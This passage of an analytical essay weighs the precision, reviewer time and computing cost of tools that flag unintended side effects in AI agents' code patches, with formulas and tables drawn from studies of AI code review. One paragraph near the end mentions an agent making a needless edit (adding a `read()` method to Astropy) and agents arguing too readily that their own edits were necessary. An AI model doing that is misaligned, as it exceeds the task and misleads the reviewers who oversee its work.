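Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers about static analysis tools for *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*. Fourteen complained about the output, including false alarms and long, badly organised lists. Nineteen said that many tools didn't explain a problem well enough for them to judge it. One developer wanted each warning to come with a "slice" of the whole project showing what else the problem could affect. He or she described a long list without this context as "a bunch of junk to sift through". A call graph or a forward slice could provide that context. Developers may therefore prefer impact information that explains a specific warning to a list of everything a patch reaches.

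### Comments from automated reviewers

Tools that use language models to review code are still well above Google's limit. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* covers 31,073 CodeRabbit comments that developers replied to. The developers accepted 36.4% of them, rejected 56.3%, and discussed the rest. But only 9% of CodeRabbit's comments received a reply, and developers may be more likely to reply when they disagree.

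Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, report much better results for Copilot, Cursor and Codex, counting 37,512 of 53,086 comments (71%) as useful. They count most of these as useful because a person marked the discussion as resolved, which doesn't require changing any code. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) warns against treating a closed discussion as proof of a repair. So neither the 36.4% nor the 71% reliably measures precision.

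Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments and found that developers most often did not act because the suggestion was wrong or they had chosen the design deliberately. A better model could make fewer wrong suggestions, but recognising a deliberate choice would still require evidence of what the team wanted.

Written rules can provide some of that evidence. In a test on a live Java project, *SGCR* (2025) found that developers adopted 42% of comments from a reviewer that used written specifications. This was a relative increase of 90.9% over the same model without specifications, which implies a rate of about 22% for that model. Google's AutoCommenter, which cites the company's best-practice documents, has a resolution rate of nearly 40%, according to *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026). A tool that flags side effects could similarly quote the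 part of the request that an edit seems to exceed. But if developers ignored the other 58% of the specification-based comments, all of those would be false alarms by Google's definition.

### Reviewers have less time for each patch

Agents also increase the number of patches that people have to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) studied a software company that set out to double its developers' output with AI. By April 2026, developers were submitting 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load per reviewer had roughly doubled.

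| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number of approvals without comment roughly doubled. Developers did not revert a larger share of changes, but they revert a change only after somebody notices a problem, and a side effect like the shop's invoice rounding could go unnoticed for months.

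A flag that makes someone review a patch carefully can cause a long delay. Among merged pull requests with a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours in 2026, up from about 63 hours before the increase in volume. The figure was 114 hours at the peak. Difficult changes attract more comments, so review did not cause all of this delay.

Automated comments may not save reviewers time. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, cite a controlled study in which a language model's review helped expert developers find more minor problems, but didn't increase the number of serious problems they found or save them time. They also cite a study of 4,335 pull requests at one company, which found that pull requests took longer to close after the company introduced automated review.

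### Precision when side effects are rare

A tool's precision depends partly on how common side effects are. If p is the share of differences that are unintended, r is the tool's recall and f is the share of intended differences that it wrongly flags, then

precision = p × r / [p × r + (1 − p) × f]

In Pradel's test of Testora, about 15% of the differences were unintended. The results imply that Testora wrongly flagged about 8% of the intended ones with five questions and 52% with one. If these rates stay the same, 1,000 differences would produce the following flags:

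| Share of differences that are unintended | Five questions: right and wrong flags | Precision | One question: right and wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 90 and 66 | 58% | 137 and 440 | 24% |
| 5% | 30 and 75 | 29% | 46 and 490 | 9% |
| 1% | 6 and 77 | 7% | 9 and 513 | 2% |

The tool distinguishes the two kinds of difference equally well in every row. Precision falls because there are fewer side effects to find, while the number of intended differences it can wrongly flag stays high. A team can therefore expect the precision reported for a benchmark only if side effects are about as common in its own patches. This may partly explain why PatchGuru reports a precision of only 32% for Testora.

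Google's limit would be very hard to meet if only 5% of differences were unintended. With recall still at 60%, Testora would have to reduce the share of intended differences it wrongly flags from 8% to about 0.35%.

### When a flag is worth checking

A low precision can still be acceptable if a missed side effect costs far more than a check. Suppose a check costs C, a missed side effect costs M, and a flag has a probability q of being right. Checking the flag saves q × M on average, so it is worthwhile when

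q × M > C, or q > C / M

If a check takes 10 minutes and a missed side effect costs 8 hours of later work, the threshold is 10/480, or about 2%. Both versions of Testora pass easily when 5% of differences are unintended. In fact, a team could justify checking every difference without any filter:

| What the team checks, out of 1,000 differences | Side effects found | Hours spent checking | Hours saved, after subtracting the checks |
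|---|---|---|---|
| Flags from five questions | 30 | 18 | 222 |
| Flags from one question | 46 | 89 | 279 |
| Every difference | 50 | 167 | 233 |

By this calculation, the one-question version is best even though more than 90% of its flags are wrong. But no real team meets the calculation's assumptions that reviewers have unlimited time, recognise every side effect they check, and read the five-hundredth flag as carefully as the first.

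Limited time alone reverses the ranking. If reviewers have 20 hours for these 1,000 differences, they can make 120 checks of 10 minutes each. That is enough to check all the flags from five questions, which finds 30 side effects. Checking 120 of the one-question flags at random finds about 10, and checking 120 differences at random finds 6. For a busy reviewer, C should also include the value of what they could have done instead of each check, such as reading another patch.

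Lost trust raises the threshold further. Let W be any extra cost of a wrong flag beyond the time spent checking it. Showing the flag is then worthwhile when

q × M > C + (1 − q) × W, or q > (C + W) / (M + W)

Suppose each wrong flag makes people skim later ones, and the team eventually loses another two hours as a result. The threshold for showing a flag then rises from 2% to 22%. Flags from five questions, at 29%, are still worth showing, but flags from one question, at 9%, no longer are.

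Nobody seems to have measured W, so the two hours are only an illustration. Google's limit requires q to be at least 90%. Under the formula, if a missed problem does eight hours' worth of damage, each wrong flag would have to do about 70 hours' worth to justify that limit. If a missed problem does one hour's worth, about seven hours would be enough. Google's limit therefore makes more sense for everyday warnings than for serious side effects. Facebook also tolerated more false alarms about security and privacy than about coding style.

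### Choosing a response to a flag

The same formula can compare different responses to a flag, which differ mainly in how much damage they do when the flag is wrong. The figures below are illustrative assumptions. They are again based on a missed side effect wasting eight hours, and they exclude lost trust.

| Response | Time to check a flag | Extra cost if the flag is wrong | Flag should be right at least |
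|---|---|---|---|
| Move the affected code up a list | 1 minute | None | 0.2% of the time |
| Comment on the pull request | 10 minutes | None | 2% of the time |
| Ask the agent to justify the edit | 2 minutes | 30 minutes, in case the agent makes a needless change | 6% of the time |
| Block the merge | 10 minutes | 4 hours of delay | 35% of the time |
| Revert the edit automatically | None | 8 hours, in case the patch needed the edit | 50% of the time |

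Ranking suits weak evidence, such as a call-graph link, because a reader can stop at any point. Yang and colleagues evaluate ranked comments from automated reviewers by counting how many known bugs appear in each reviewer's top few. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5 in Copilot CLI, found 71.9% of the bugs within its top five comments. If it always made five comments, only about one in seven would identify the known bug, though the others could be correct about other problems. Every pull request in this benchmark has a known bug, so the result doesn't measure how many comments the reviewer would make on a harmless patch. The reviewers were also worse at finding bugs that required reasoning about distant code, where most side effects occur.

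Posting a finding as a comment requires better evidence than adding it to a list, because a comment interrupts the reader. A comment with the old and new invoice totals is much quicker to check than one with only a warning that `invoice.render` may have changed.

Asking the agent to justify an edit saves the reviewer time, but the answer can be wrong. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested six language models as reviewers. When asked only whether a program was correct, they rejected 10.6% of correct programs. This rose to 14.0% when they also had to explain their judgement, and to 16.0% when they also had to propose a fix. The share of faulty programs they accepted barely changed, from 1.0% to 0.8%. An agent defending its own patch may behave differently, and could argue too readily that an edit was necessary. The question may also prompt a needless edit, as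 it did for the agent that added a `read()` method to Astropy. It is safer to tell the agent to quote the part of the request that requires the edit, and not to change any code until someone has read the answer.

Checks that block a merge should almost never be wrong. Sadowski and colleagues say that the Google teams who ask for blocking checks usually have very specific ones with no false alarms. For an agent's patch, a check for edits to files that the owner has explicitly put off limits would qualify. Call-graph flags are wrong too often to block a merge, as are Testora's flags, which have a precision of 29%.

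Automatic reversion requires the highest precision because nobody checks the flag first. At 29% precision, reverting 105 flagged edits would prevent 30 side effects and save 240 hours, but the other 75 reversions would be wrong and waste 600 hours. Even a correct flag doesn't always justify a reversion. Reverting the shop's Unit A, for example, would undo the task. Unit C, the shorter timeout, is a better candidate, but asking the owner about it would take a minute and could not break anything.

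### The cost of computing

Testora takes an average of 12.3 minutes per pull request, mostly to build the project and run tests. Pradel estimates that this would add about 40% to the computing time an average paying GitHub project already uses for automated checks on each new pull request, and 43% each time a developer updates one. Language-model use costs $0.003 per pull request. Checking all 525 pull requests in the main experiment would take about 108 hours of machine time and $1.60 of model use.

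Some uses of extra computing improve bug detection much more for their cost than others. Yang and colleagues found that prompting automated reviewers to explore more of the project improved detection by up to 5.8% and raised the cost by 10%. Using several agents improved it by 4.7% but multiplied the cost by 5.55. More reasoning raised one model's detection rate from 36% to 57%, at 23 times the cost.

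A developer's time still costs far more than most of this. At $60 an hour, a 10-minute check costs $10, which would pay for Testora's model use on more than 3,000 pull requests, though not for the machines that run the tests. So it usually makes sense to run more tests before showing someone a flag. If the tests find no difference, as with the shop's `tax.report`, the tool can move the flag to the bottom of the list. It shouldn't delete the flag, because tests can miss a real side effect, as a test of the shipping quote would if it ran against a fast server.
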